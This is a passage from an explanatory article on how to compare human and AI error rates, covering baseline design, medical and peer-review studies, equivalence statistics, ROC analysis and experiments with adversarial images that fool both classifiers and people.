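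Cowley and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and admitted only those who had never taken part in one of the team's tasks. Researchers should also keep members of their own team out of the baseline, because their ideas about how to do the task could skew the results. Online participants may not pay attention, so Cowley and colleagues included very easy trials and attention checks, and analysed the answers of the 134 people who remained after quality checks.

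A small pilot before the main study shows whether people understand the instructions, whether the equipment works and how long the task takes. Mechanical Turk pays per completed task, which can reward haste and leave slow workers badly paid. Cowley and colleagues timed their pilot participants and set a payment per task that came to roughly $15 an hour.

Researchers then have to decide how much time people get, what practice they have beforehand and what they may look up. If people will use reference books in the real job, a test without them overstates their errors. Fatigue belongs in the test if the question is who should do a long and tiring job, but not if the question is whether people can recognise an object after one example. (Experiments can vary such constraints one at a time, which a single head-to-head test cannot do.)

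People and the algorithm should face the same items, or at least items of the same kind and difficulty. Cowley and colleagues chose 200 trials for the direct comparison, collected 50 people's responses to each, and gave every participant the trials in random order. They also suggest dropping trials so hard that people may give up. Dropping them can keep participants engaged, but it also removes items that people would have failed, so any conclusion should cover only the remaining trials.

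Their results show why researchers should report different kinds of trial separately. On hard trials with the kinds of object that had five examples, the algorithm was right 80 percent of the time and people 72 percent. When the right answer was the object with a single example, the algorithm was right 37 percent of the time and people 70 percent. An overall average would have depended on how many trials of each kind the researchers included.

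Scoring is simple when each question has one right answer. Diagnoses, essays and reviews need judges, who may be harsher or more lenient with an answer if they know it came from a machine. Researchers usually remove anything that identifies the source, mix the human and machine answers, and give them to at least two judges who use the same scoring guide. The judges' agreement shows how much the scores depend on who gives them. Researchers can also ask the judges to guess whether a person or a machine wrote each answer, since removing names does not help if the style reveals the source.

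### What published baselines leave out

Many publications omit details that readers need to judge the human baseline. Cowley and colleagues found well-known language tests that had human scores but no information on how many people took part, how they were recruited or how much their scores varied. They also describe a claim, based on a single human annotator, that an image classifier had surpassed human performance.

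Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to develop a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They turned its recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 published baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chat assistants and similar products. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably, even though developers often call their models "super-human".

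Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a separate reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report the human statistics and any differences between the tests that the people and the model took. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible, and give another point of reference.

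Some researchers decide on principle not to include a human baseline. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI systems on building financial spreadsheets, reports no human pass rate, partly because the rate would depend on people's experience, how much time they had and whether someone reviewed their work, and no standard exists for any of these. It bases its pass mark on what the work requires and estimates how long a person would need for each task.

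This is reasonable for a test of whether a system can do the job. But it can't support a claim that the system makes fewer errors than people, because some qualified modellers might also fail to reach the pass mark. Researchers could also measure people without a standard setting, by reporting one human error rate for work that a colleague has reviewed and another for unreviewed work.

### A language model and doctors on emergency cases

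A much-discussed medical test had better blinding than most, but its main comparison involved only two human doctors. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 series of language models with physicians in six experiments. The experiment closest to ordinary practice used the records of 76 cases from randomly selected patients in the emergency department of a large Boston hospital. For each case, o1, an older model and two experienced physicians listed possible diagnoses at three stages: when staff judged the urgency on arrival (triage), when an emergency doctor first examined the patient, and when the patient was admitted to a ward or intensive care.

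Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. They counted a list as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right in 51 cases, one physician in 42 and the other in 38. By admission, when the records contained more information, the model's lead over the better physician had shrunk to two cases, while the physicians were seven cases apart. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

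The scorers also guessed whether each list came from a person or an AI model. One answered "can't tell" 94.4 percent of the time and the other 83.6 percent. Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful, and for most lists it evidently was. But the second scorer identified the source correctly in 15.2 percent of cases and incorrectly in only about 1 percent, so in about one case in six this scorer's opinion of AI could have affected the score. The two scorers also gave the same score only 54 percent of the time, although the scale had five possible scores and many of their disagreements may have been small.

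Two physicians are too few to represent the profession, however many cases they read. The study's other experiments drew on hundreds of clinicians, but mostly by reusing results from earlier studies. In one, the model answered questions about the treatment of five patients and got a median score of 89 percent, compared with 34 percent for physicians who could use ordinary reference sources. The physicians' results came from an earlier study, and two physicians later graded the model's answers with that study's scoring guide, so some of the gap could come from stricter or more lenient grading. Only a very large difference in grading could explain all 55 points, but smaller gaps are easier to explain this way. On six difficult diagnostic cases, the model led physicians with ordinary resources by about 20 points, and the data were also compatible with no lead.

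People and models in the study worked only from text. A doctor in an emergency department can see that a patient is grey or hear that she is short of breath, and those signs may never reach the record. The physicians' error rates of 45 and 50 percent at triage therefore apply to doctors who read about patients without examining them. Also, not every missed diagnosis would have been a mistake in care. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency staff often need to decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where to send the patient, and that they can do this before they know the diagnosis. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

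The model's age may instead make the study understate what current AI systems can do. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and newer models had replaced it by the time the journal Science published the study in April 2026. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do as well or better. The study's results are poor evidence about the weaknesses of current models, but the physicians' answers remain useful because researchers can give new models the same cases.

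An early version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reported similar results but described the models as superior even to expert physicians. The version in *Science* says only that the model "outperformed physician baselines", which is closer to what a comparison with particular groups of physicians can show.

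### Reviewers who could stop at the first fatal flaw

In October 2026, Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues released *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials* as a preprint, before peer review. According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, the best of 15 language models, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 percent of the errors that researchers had deliberately added to three manuscripts. Human reviewers of the same manuscripts had found 27 percent.

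Those reviewers had taken part in an experiment published in 2008. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review and academic publishing, describes how the experimenters added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers that a journal had accepted, then sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. On average, they found only 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites the experiment as evidence that reviewers are not usually good at finding serious flaws.

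The 2008 reviewers did not know about the added errors, and nobody had asked them to list every error in the papers. Reviewers ordinarily advise an editor whether to publish, and one fatal flaw is enough to recommend rejection. A reviewer who noticed all nine major errors but explained only the worst three when recommending rejection would score 33 percent, the same as a reviewer who noticed only three. The low human figure therefore reflects both errors that reviewers missed and errors that they saw no need to report.

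Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Science's news section that the comparison is somewhat unfair because a language model will not stop looking, according to Geekweek. The models also had the benefit of later guidelines for running clinical trials, some of which were not yet in common use in 2008.

It is hard to say how much of the gap these differences explain. Many reviewers evidently carried on after the first major error, since the average was close to three. They must also have missed some of the errors they left out. To separate the errors reviewers miss from those they notice but leave out, researchers could ask new reviewers for a complete list, pay them for the time it takes and give the models the same instructions.

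The models may also have succeeded because they had seen the original papers or discussions of the 2008 experiment during training. To test this, Rust's team added the same kinds of error to 58 clinical trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training ended, and gave the models no internet access. The best model found 99 percent of these errors, so memory is unlikely to explain its result. The second test included no new human reviewers, however, so it does not improve the human baseline.

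Two other language models scored the reviews by deciding which errors each had found, according to Гоменюк (2026) in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, a report for the Russian science magazine N+1. They were not told who had written each review, and they used a fixed answer key, which leaves less room for favouritism than a general judgement of quality would.

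A reviewer can also reach a high detection rate by reporting problems in every manuscript. When manuscripts had no added errors, the models still reported a problem in 14 to 29 percent of cases. Suppose an editor uses a model to check 100 manuscripts for one kind of error, and ten contain it. If the model catches 96 percent of real errors and raises a false alarm on 20 percent of sound manuscripts, it will correctly flag about ten manuscripts and wrongly flag 18. Comparing overall accuracy would also require a false-alarm rate for the human reviewers. Some apparent false alarms may be correct, since the models found problems in unaltered papers from leading medical journals, most often conclusions that the results did not fully support.

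A study released a few days earlier used a stronger human baseline. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, took their human reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on draft papers. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that they compared 134 of these reviews with a Claude model's reviews of the same papers. Another company's model judged the pairs and picked the AI review every time. Three former journal editors looked at ten randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review 87 percent of the time, which is 26 of 30 judgements if each editor judged all ten.

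This result is harder to blame on careless or unpaid reviewers. But the judges were choosing the better review, not counting errors, and a clearer, more thorough review can still miss a mistake that the other one caught. King and Worthington's study is therefore good evidence that AI systems can write reviews that editors prefer. It can't supply the human error rate missing from Rust's study, because nobody knew in advance which errors the papers contained.

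## Statistics for showing that two error rates differ or match

A head-to-head test gives one error rate for people and another for the machine, and both would differ somewhat with other items or other people. Researchers use an ordinary significance test to check whether the gap between the rates would be surprising if the true rates were equal. If it would not be, they call the difference "not significant", and many then write that there was no difference. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76 to 85 percent of articles that discussed a nonsignificant result took it to mean that the effect did not exist. Only 4 to 8 percent explicitly said that the study might have missed a real effect.

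Small studies often miss real differences, so a company that wants to report "no significant difference" between its software and doctors could most easily do so by testing very few cases.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority

No test can show that two rates are exactly equal, but an equivalence test can show that they differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the machine's error rate is higher than the human rate by at least the margin, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is lower by at least the margin. Rejecting both hypotheses shows that the rates are equivalent within that margin.

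Researchers can make the same decision from a confidence interval. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, two tests at the usual 5 percent level both succeed exactly when the 90 percent interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90 percent because each test leaves out 5 percent at one end. A draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets a stricter standard, a 95 percent interval.

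A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two tests that make up an equivalence test. It checks whether the machine's error rate could be higher than people's by more than the margin, so a machine that makes far fewer errors passes easily. That suits a hospital deciding whether to buy the machine, but a claim that people and the machine have the same error rate needs the full equivalence test.

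Suppose people answer 1,000 independent items and get 8.0 percent wrong, and a machine answers another 1,000 and gets 8.5 percent wrong. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,000 + 0.085 × 0.915 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0123, or 1.23 percentage points.

The 90 percent interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, so it runs from about −1.5 to 2.5 points. The data show equivalence within 3 points but don't show it within 2. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, distinguishes four possible results of testing for both difference and equivalence. The table gives an invented example of each, with a 3-point margin.

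| Items each | Human error rate | Machine error rate | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% | 8.5% | −1.5 to 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 8% | 9% | −5.5 to 7.5 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 8% | 12% | 1.8 to 6.2 | Yes | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 8% | 9% | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

With 100 items each, we can conclude almost nothing about the difference, because the machine might err 5.5 points less often than people or 7.5 points more often, which would be nearly double the human rate. Yet a paper that reported only significance would describe this result in the same words as the one from 1,000 items.

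Showing equivalence within a narrower margin requires more test items. If both true error rates were 8 percent, researchers would need about 3,150 items per group for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 2 percentage points, and four times as many for a margin of 1 percentage point.

### Who sets the margin

The people whom extra errors would harm, or people who understand that harm, should set the margin before anybody sees the results. Otherwise a developer who has seen an interval ending at 2.5 points can choose a margin of 3 and claim success. The European Medicines Agency wants margins to be based on knowledge of the disease and patients' experience, and it recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. It also does not let a company plan a wider margin because the company expects its product to have other advantages. By the same reasoning, a diagnostic program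 should not get a wider margin because it is fast. The hospital can weigh the program's speed against its errors after measuring both.

Lakens is more permissive, and suggests that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. The European Medicines Agency rejects margins chosen because they are achievable, and says that researchers should admit that a trial of feasible size can't settle the question. For the 100-item test, Lakens's suggestion would give a margin of about 11 points, and the result in the table would count as equivalence. Such a margin may be tolerable in exploratory psychology, where readers can see it and disregard the conclusion, but a hospital should not rely on it.

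A margin of a fixed number of percentage points also allows a larger relative increase in errors when the human error rate is low. If people err on 8 percent of items, a 3-point margin allows a machine to err on almost 11 percent. If people err on 1 percent, the same margin allows almost four times as many errors. Researchers can instead set the margin as a ratio, as drug regulators do. Tomek and colleagues note that in tests of how the body absorbs a drug, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the new drug's absorption to the reference drug's must lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

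Careless measurement can make different error rates look equivalent. Suppose a machine errs on 5 percent of two-option questions and people on 10 percent, but the answer key is wrong for a random tenth of the questions. The measured error rates will be about 14 and 18 percent, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4. With enough questions, an equivalence test with a margin of 4.5 points would then wrongly find the two rates equivalent. A test so easy that nobody makes a mistake would also make any two systems look equivalent.

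### Samples of people and samples of items

The worked example accounts for chance in the choice of items but not in the choice of people. In *ReXVQA* (2025), three radiologists read 200 chest X-ray cases and got 65.7, 69.7 and 77.3 percent right. The best model beat all three with 83.8 percent. But if the three are a random sample of radiologists, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average radiologist's score on these cases runs from roughly 56 to 86 percent, which includes the model's score.

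The problem is much worse with two readers, as in Brodeur and colleagues' emergency-department test, because two scores give very little information about how much doctors vary. Statisticians allow for this by widening the interval, multiplying the standard error by about 2 for a large group, 4.3 for three readers and 12.7 for two. If only the two lower-scoring radiologists had taken part, the interval would have run from about 42 to 93 percent.

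Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculated how far extra cases can make up for having fewer readers in a study designed to detect a given difference in accuracy between two kinds of heart scan. The study would need 170 cases with six readers and 213 with five, but with three readers even 2,000 cases would not be enough. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any conclusion about readers in general. A study with fewer can still draw conclusions about its own readers, as long as it states that limit.

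Researchers also have to decide whether their conclusions apply only to the items in the test. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant for the questions in the test but not for similar questions in general.

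A mixed-effects model can estimate variation between people and between items together. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* warns that researchers who average over either one may draw conclusions that hold only for the people or items they happened to use. But not every mixed-effects model includes both kinds of variation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of the same scientific papers. When the researchers averaged results within each paper, the difference in factual correctness between GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human reviewer was barely significant (p = 0.046). A mixed-effects model of individual review comments gave p < 0.001, which they attribute to greater statistical power. However, their model accounts only for variation between papers, not between individual reviewers, so the smaller p-value is no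 reason to extend the finding to other reviewers.

Related questions can also make a test look more precise than it is. A reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and somebody who misreads the passage may get them all wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for shared passages made the standard error about three times as large on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

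### The same items and repeated runs

If people and a machine answer the same items, researchers can compare them item by item, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty between items. Suppose one person and a machine answer the same 1,000 questions, and the person gets 80 wrong and the machine 85. If both fail on 60 of them, the person alone fails on 20 and the machine alone on 25. Only those 45 questions affect the comparison. The 90 percent interval for the difference shrinks to between −0.6 and 1.6 points, so the paired test shows that the rates are equivalent within the 2-point margin, which the unpaired test did not.

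Pairing narrows the interval only if the person and the AI system tend to fail on the same questions. If their errors are unrelated, they will share only about seven, and the paired interval will be as wide as the unpaired one. Pairing also doesn't account for differences between people, so the narrower interval still applies only to the person tested.

Running a model several times on each question reduces the noise from variation in its answers to the same question. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. An analyst who counts ten runs on 100 questions as 1,000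 independent answers will report a confidence interval that is far too narrow.

The variation between runs is worth reporting. In NIST's analysis, a set of language models averaged about 83 percent on two groups of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table questions, each question's results varied less from run to run, but the questions differed more from one another. Repeating the questions would therefore expose more of the errors on the logic questions. Researchers who can't do many runs may still be able to estimate such patterns. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a statistical method whose estimates from five runs per task closely followed the results of 80 runs.

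Miller advises against removing this variation by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, unless researchers want to study the model at that lower temperature. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most likely answer. It will always get a true-or-false question right if it used to do so 60 percent of the time, and always get it wrong if it used to be right 40 percent of the time. In one of Miller's examples, this change alone raises the average score from 67 to 75 percent.

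### Errors that have not happened yet

A program that makes no mistakes in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If it makes none in n independent trials, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on its error rate is approximately 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from finding the error rate p at which the program would have only a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes, so that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The solution is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

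Suppose a program checks 300 prescriptions and approves no dangerous doses. Its rate of dangerous approvals could still be as high as 1 percent, or 500 a year in a hospital that handles 50,000 prescriptions. If the hospital's pharmacists approve a dangerous dose once in every 1,000 prescriptions, even a perfect program would need about 3,000 error-free trials to show that it does better. Ten runs on each of 300 prescriptions would not count as 3,000 trials. The trials also have to resemble the program's real work, just as a test of driving on ice can't rely on error-free miles on dry roads.

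### Misses and false alarms

Two readers can have the same error rate but make different kinds of mistake. Suppose a radiologist and a program each read 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a fracture. The radiologist misses 10 fractures and wrongly reports 70, while the program misses 50 and wrongly reports 30. Each makes 80 errors, a rate of 8 percent, but a patient with a fracture is five times as likely to go home untreated if the hospital relies on the program.

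Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a reader catches, which is 90 percent for the radiologist and 50 percent for the program. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly clears. A program usually gives each image a score and reports a fracture when the score passes a threshold. If its operator lowers the threshold, the program catches more fractures but also raises more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

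The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random image with a fracture scores higher than a random image without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who only answers "fracture" or "no fracture" produces a single point on this plot rather than a curve.

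Researchers often average the operating points of several doctors and compare the result with a program's curve, but this can make the doctors look worse than they are. For example, two equally skilled doctors might differ in how readily they report a fracture. One catches 95 percent of fractures, with false alarms on 40 percent of healthy patients, and the other catches 60 percent, with false alarms on 5 percent. Their average is 77.5 percent sensitivity with 22.5 percent false alarms. But under the standard bell-curve model, either doctor could catch about 87 percent of fractures at that false-alarm rate by reporting them more or less readily. A program exactly as good as both doctors would therefore appear to beat their average by about 10 points.

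Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *Human Versus Machine*, say that comparing the mean human point with a model's curve always underestimates people. The effect grows as the doctors' caution varies more, and is negligible if they all work at about the same point. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, give an example of each case. They fitted a summary curve through the doctors' points, using methods that medical researchers had developed for combining diagnostic studies. In a well-known skin cancer study, only four of 22 dermatologists did worse than the "average dermatologist". The area under the dermatologists' summary curve was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the AI model. In a study of pneumonia on chest X-rays, the average was close to the curve, but the sample was small, with four radiologists and about 60 cases of pneumonia. The area was 0.77 for the model and 0.73 for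 the radiologists. The radiologists' interval, 0.66 to 0.83, includes the model's area, which undermines the original claim that the model was significantly better.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated most of the doctors' results by eye from published graphs, so their figures are approximate. Merry and colleagues also object to a simpler human curve, drawn by joining the best doctors' points, because doctors work in the range that suits their patients, so there is little data at the ends of the curve. A fitted curve has a similar weakness where it extends to thresholds none of the doctors used.

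### When costs and prevalence decide

Whether people or a machine should do a job can depend on how common the condition is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* combines these with the operating points to find the expected cost of each option:

expected cost per patient = prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

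The table applies this to the radiologist and the program above, first with the original 100 fractures in 1,000 X-rays and then with only 10.

| | 100 fractures in 1,000 | 10 fractures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 10 misses, 70 false alarms | 1 miss, 77 false alarms |
| Program | 50 misses, 30 false alarms | 5 misses, 33 false alarms |
| The radiologist is the better choice if a miss is worse than | 1 false alarm | 11 false alarms |

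If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, an emergency department where 10 percent of X-rays show a fracture should prefer the radiologist, and a screening service where 1 percent do should prefer the program, even though each reader's error rates are the same in both settings. The hospital should also check whether lowering the program's threshold would improve its results.

Merry and colleagues recommend reporting a "dominance table", which lists who is best for each range of costs and prevalence. In their invented comparison of two models with 15 specialists, both models and three of the specialists are each best in at least one range. The method doesn't yet allow for sampling error, so the best of the 15 specialists in a given range may have been lucky with the test cases. A hospital should test that specialist and the models on new cases before relying on the result.

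### Serious and minor errors

Misses also vary in how much harm they do, so *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) counts critical errors separately from errors of any kind. Across the sets of reports it compares, the average number of errors per report ranged from 0.22 to 0.49, roughly a twofold difference, while the average number of critical errors ranged from 0.03 to 0.28, a ninefold difference. The reports came from different datasets, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems that wrote them, but they show that total error counts can hide large differences in critical errors.

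One way to combine the counts is to weight each kind of error. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, people make 78 minor errors and 2 serious ones, and a machine makes 52 minor errors and 8 serious ones. The machine makes fewer errors in total but does more harm if a serious error is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a minor one. As with the margin, people who understand the consequences should choose the weights before they see the results.

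Weighting makes the comparison depend heavily on a few rare events. Two serious errors in 1,000 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000, and eight are compatible with a rate of about 3.5 to 16. These ranges overlap, so a hospital that cares mainly about serious errors would need a much larger test, or one with more of the cases where such errors occur.

Judges may also disagree about what counts as an error. In the X-ray study, radiologists flagged 369 problems in AI-generated reports, but only 74 of these were flagged by more than one reviewer.

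## Experiments that give people and machines the same constraints

If people get instructions and practice before a test and a machine gets neither, the comparison is unfair, and a larger sample only makes it more precise. Researchers therefore try to give people and machines equivalent information, instructions, practice, time and answer options. If a gap between their results disappears under these matched conditions, the original test may have produced it. A gap that remains is better evidence that people and machines differ in what they can do.

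Firestone calls such comparisons "species-fair" and borrows the method from psychologists who study infants and animals. Infants drop their favourite toys, which may mean that they don't know things fall or only that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed them small puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated without support. The infants looked longer at the floating object, as if they had expected it to fall.

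The same method confirmed a difference between chimpanzees and people. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts can't form the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases, but never the rules for building complex sentences.

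### Three guidelines

Firestone's first guideline is to put human-like limits on machines. A program that plays a video game may see the whole map at once and react faster than any person. Either advantage could explain strategies that look inhuman. Researchers can remove both before concluding that the program plans differently from people.

The second guideline is to put machine-like limits on people. A classifier that can only pick from a list of labels cannot answer "looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one", so researchers can make people choose from the same list.

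The third approach is to align the task with each participant, even if that means using different materials. Psychologists who study reward give rats water, children stickers and adults money, because each group values different things. Firestone gives an example from machine vision. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Classifiers got worse gradually on the same patches, which one research team took as a fundamental difference, but that team had selected the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing the classifier instead, its accuracy also dropped sharply, although people and the classifier still relied on different parts of the picture.

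Firestone also counts some retraining as alignment. People shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin call it a cat, but many classifiers label it an elephant. When researchers trained classifiers on pictures whose texture gave no clue to the object, the classifiers also used shape. Firestone concludes that the original classifiers could already use shape but did not need to. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that networks of this kind can learn to use shape. Anyone who relies on the original classifier will still get its errors.

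One difference between people and machines remains after applying all three guidelines. In 2018, researchers trained nine image classifiers to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all performed at or near chance. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best classifier was no better than chance after a million. Blurring the images would not have helped the classifiers, people and classifiers chose between the same two answers, and nobody had tailored the shapes to people. Firestone therefore accepts this as a real difference, though only for classifiers of that kind.

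### Pictures made to fool a machine

Critics of machine vision often cite adversarial images, which are pictures designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer, because they cause errors that no person would make. The usual method is to start with an ordinary photograph and search for small pixel changes that together push the classifier towards another label, so that it calls a school bus an ostrich. People still see the same bus, perhaps with some faint noise.

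Firestone points out that some of these changes are too small to alter any pixel on an ordinary screen. A change that the screen doesn't show can't fool people, so their correct answers aren't evidence of how they would process it if they could see it.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, limited both the classifiers and the people. They fitted ten classifiers with a filter that blurs the outer parts of a picture as the eye does, and then looked for changes to pictures that fooled all ten. These changes altered brightness by up to 32 steps on a scale of 255, which is enough to see. 38 people saw pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". At that speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small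 effect becomes measurable. Researchers also believe that a brief glimpse leaves the brain little time for feedback between its visual areas, and these classifiers have no such feedback.

Any noise might make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. On two classifiers reserved for testing, the upright patterns succeeded 57 to 89 percent of the time, while the flipped ones changed less than 1.5 percent of answers.

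The alterations also affected people. Of the 35 who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate than on the flipped control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same numbers of participants, so the data are probably the same. It puts the increase in human errors over the flipped control at 4 to 9 percentage points.

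This supports the claim that the same conditions produce errors in both people and machines, at least for people who get only a glimpse. But the upright changes may also have hidden more of the details that people needed, such as the shape of an ear, than the flipped ones did. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people were wrong on 13.5 percent of the altered pictures and 8.9 percent of the controls. They accept that hidden details may explain part of the original effect.

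Another of Elsayed and colleagues' tests is harder to explain in this way. They altered a picture of an aeroplane, for example, so that classifiers would lean towards "dog", and then made people choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of an aeroplane shouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat, yet people chose the targeted label more than half the time. This is some evidence that people and machines give the same wrong answers, although people weren't offered a right answer.

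### Choosing among a machine's labels

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) constrained only the people. They collected published adversarial images, including patterns that look meaningless to people but that a classifier labels with high confidence as a bagel or a pinwheel. In most of their eight experiments, participants guessed which label the machine had given. In the first experiment, participants chose between the machine's label and a random one, and they picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent.

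For the later experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalyzed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and calculated how often people agreed with the machine on average, which gives a very different impression.

| What participants chose from | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
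|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label and a random label | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight patterns resembling television static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Nine digits, for altered handwritten digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
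| Two labels, for photographs altered in one corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Two labels, for objects with altered surfaces | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the machine about once. Anyone with two or more matches therefore counted as above chance, as did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45 percent of a group of blindfolded people would count as above chance. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the machine on even half of the pictures. The share of people above chance, which Zhou and Firestone used, is good evidence that human and machine choices are related, but average agreement is the better guide to how closely.

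Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people had been ruling out implausible labels. One picture showed a bright orange curve, which the classifier called a volcano. Among random labels, "volcano" may be the only one that suggests something orange and glowing, so the researchers offered alternatives that fit the curve about as well: "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten pictures, people chose the classifier's label 28.5 percent of the time against such competing labels and 49.8 percent of the time against random ones. Chance was 25 percent. The classifier had been more than 99 percent confident with all 1,000 of its labels available.

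Agreement between people and the classifier also depended on the choice of pictures. For each of ten labels, the researchers took two patterns that the classifier recognised with equal confidence, one that people had rated most like the object and one they had rated least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the patterns rated most like the object and below chance for those rated least like it. Another experiment used pictures on which at least nine of ten classifiers agreed, but people choosing between competing labels still picked the classifiers' label less often than chance. If the same things misled people and classifiers, pictures that fool more classifiers should have fooled more people.

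These experiments test whether people and machines give the same wrong answers. The match is weak and depends heavily on the labels and pictures. The experiments can't show that people make the machine's error, because most participants were predicting the machine's answer, and those who labelled the pictures themselves had to pick a label. Zhou and Firestone compare this to saying that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one. They suggest that classifiers might also distinguish between what something looks like and what it is, if they could. Researchers could test that by training a classifier with a "none of these" option and giving people the same option.

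### Tiny changes without a time limit

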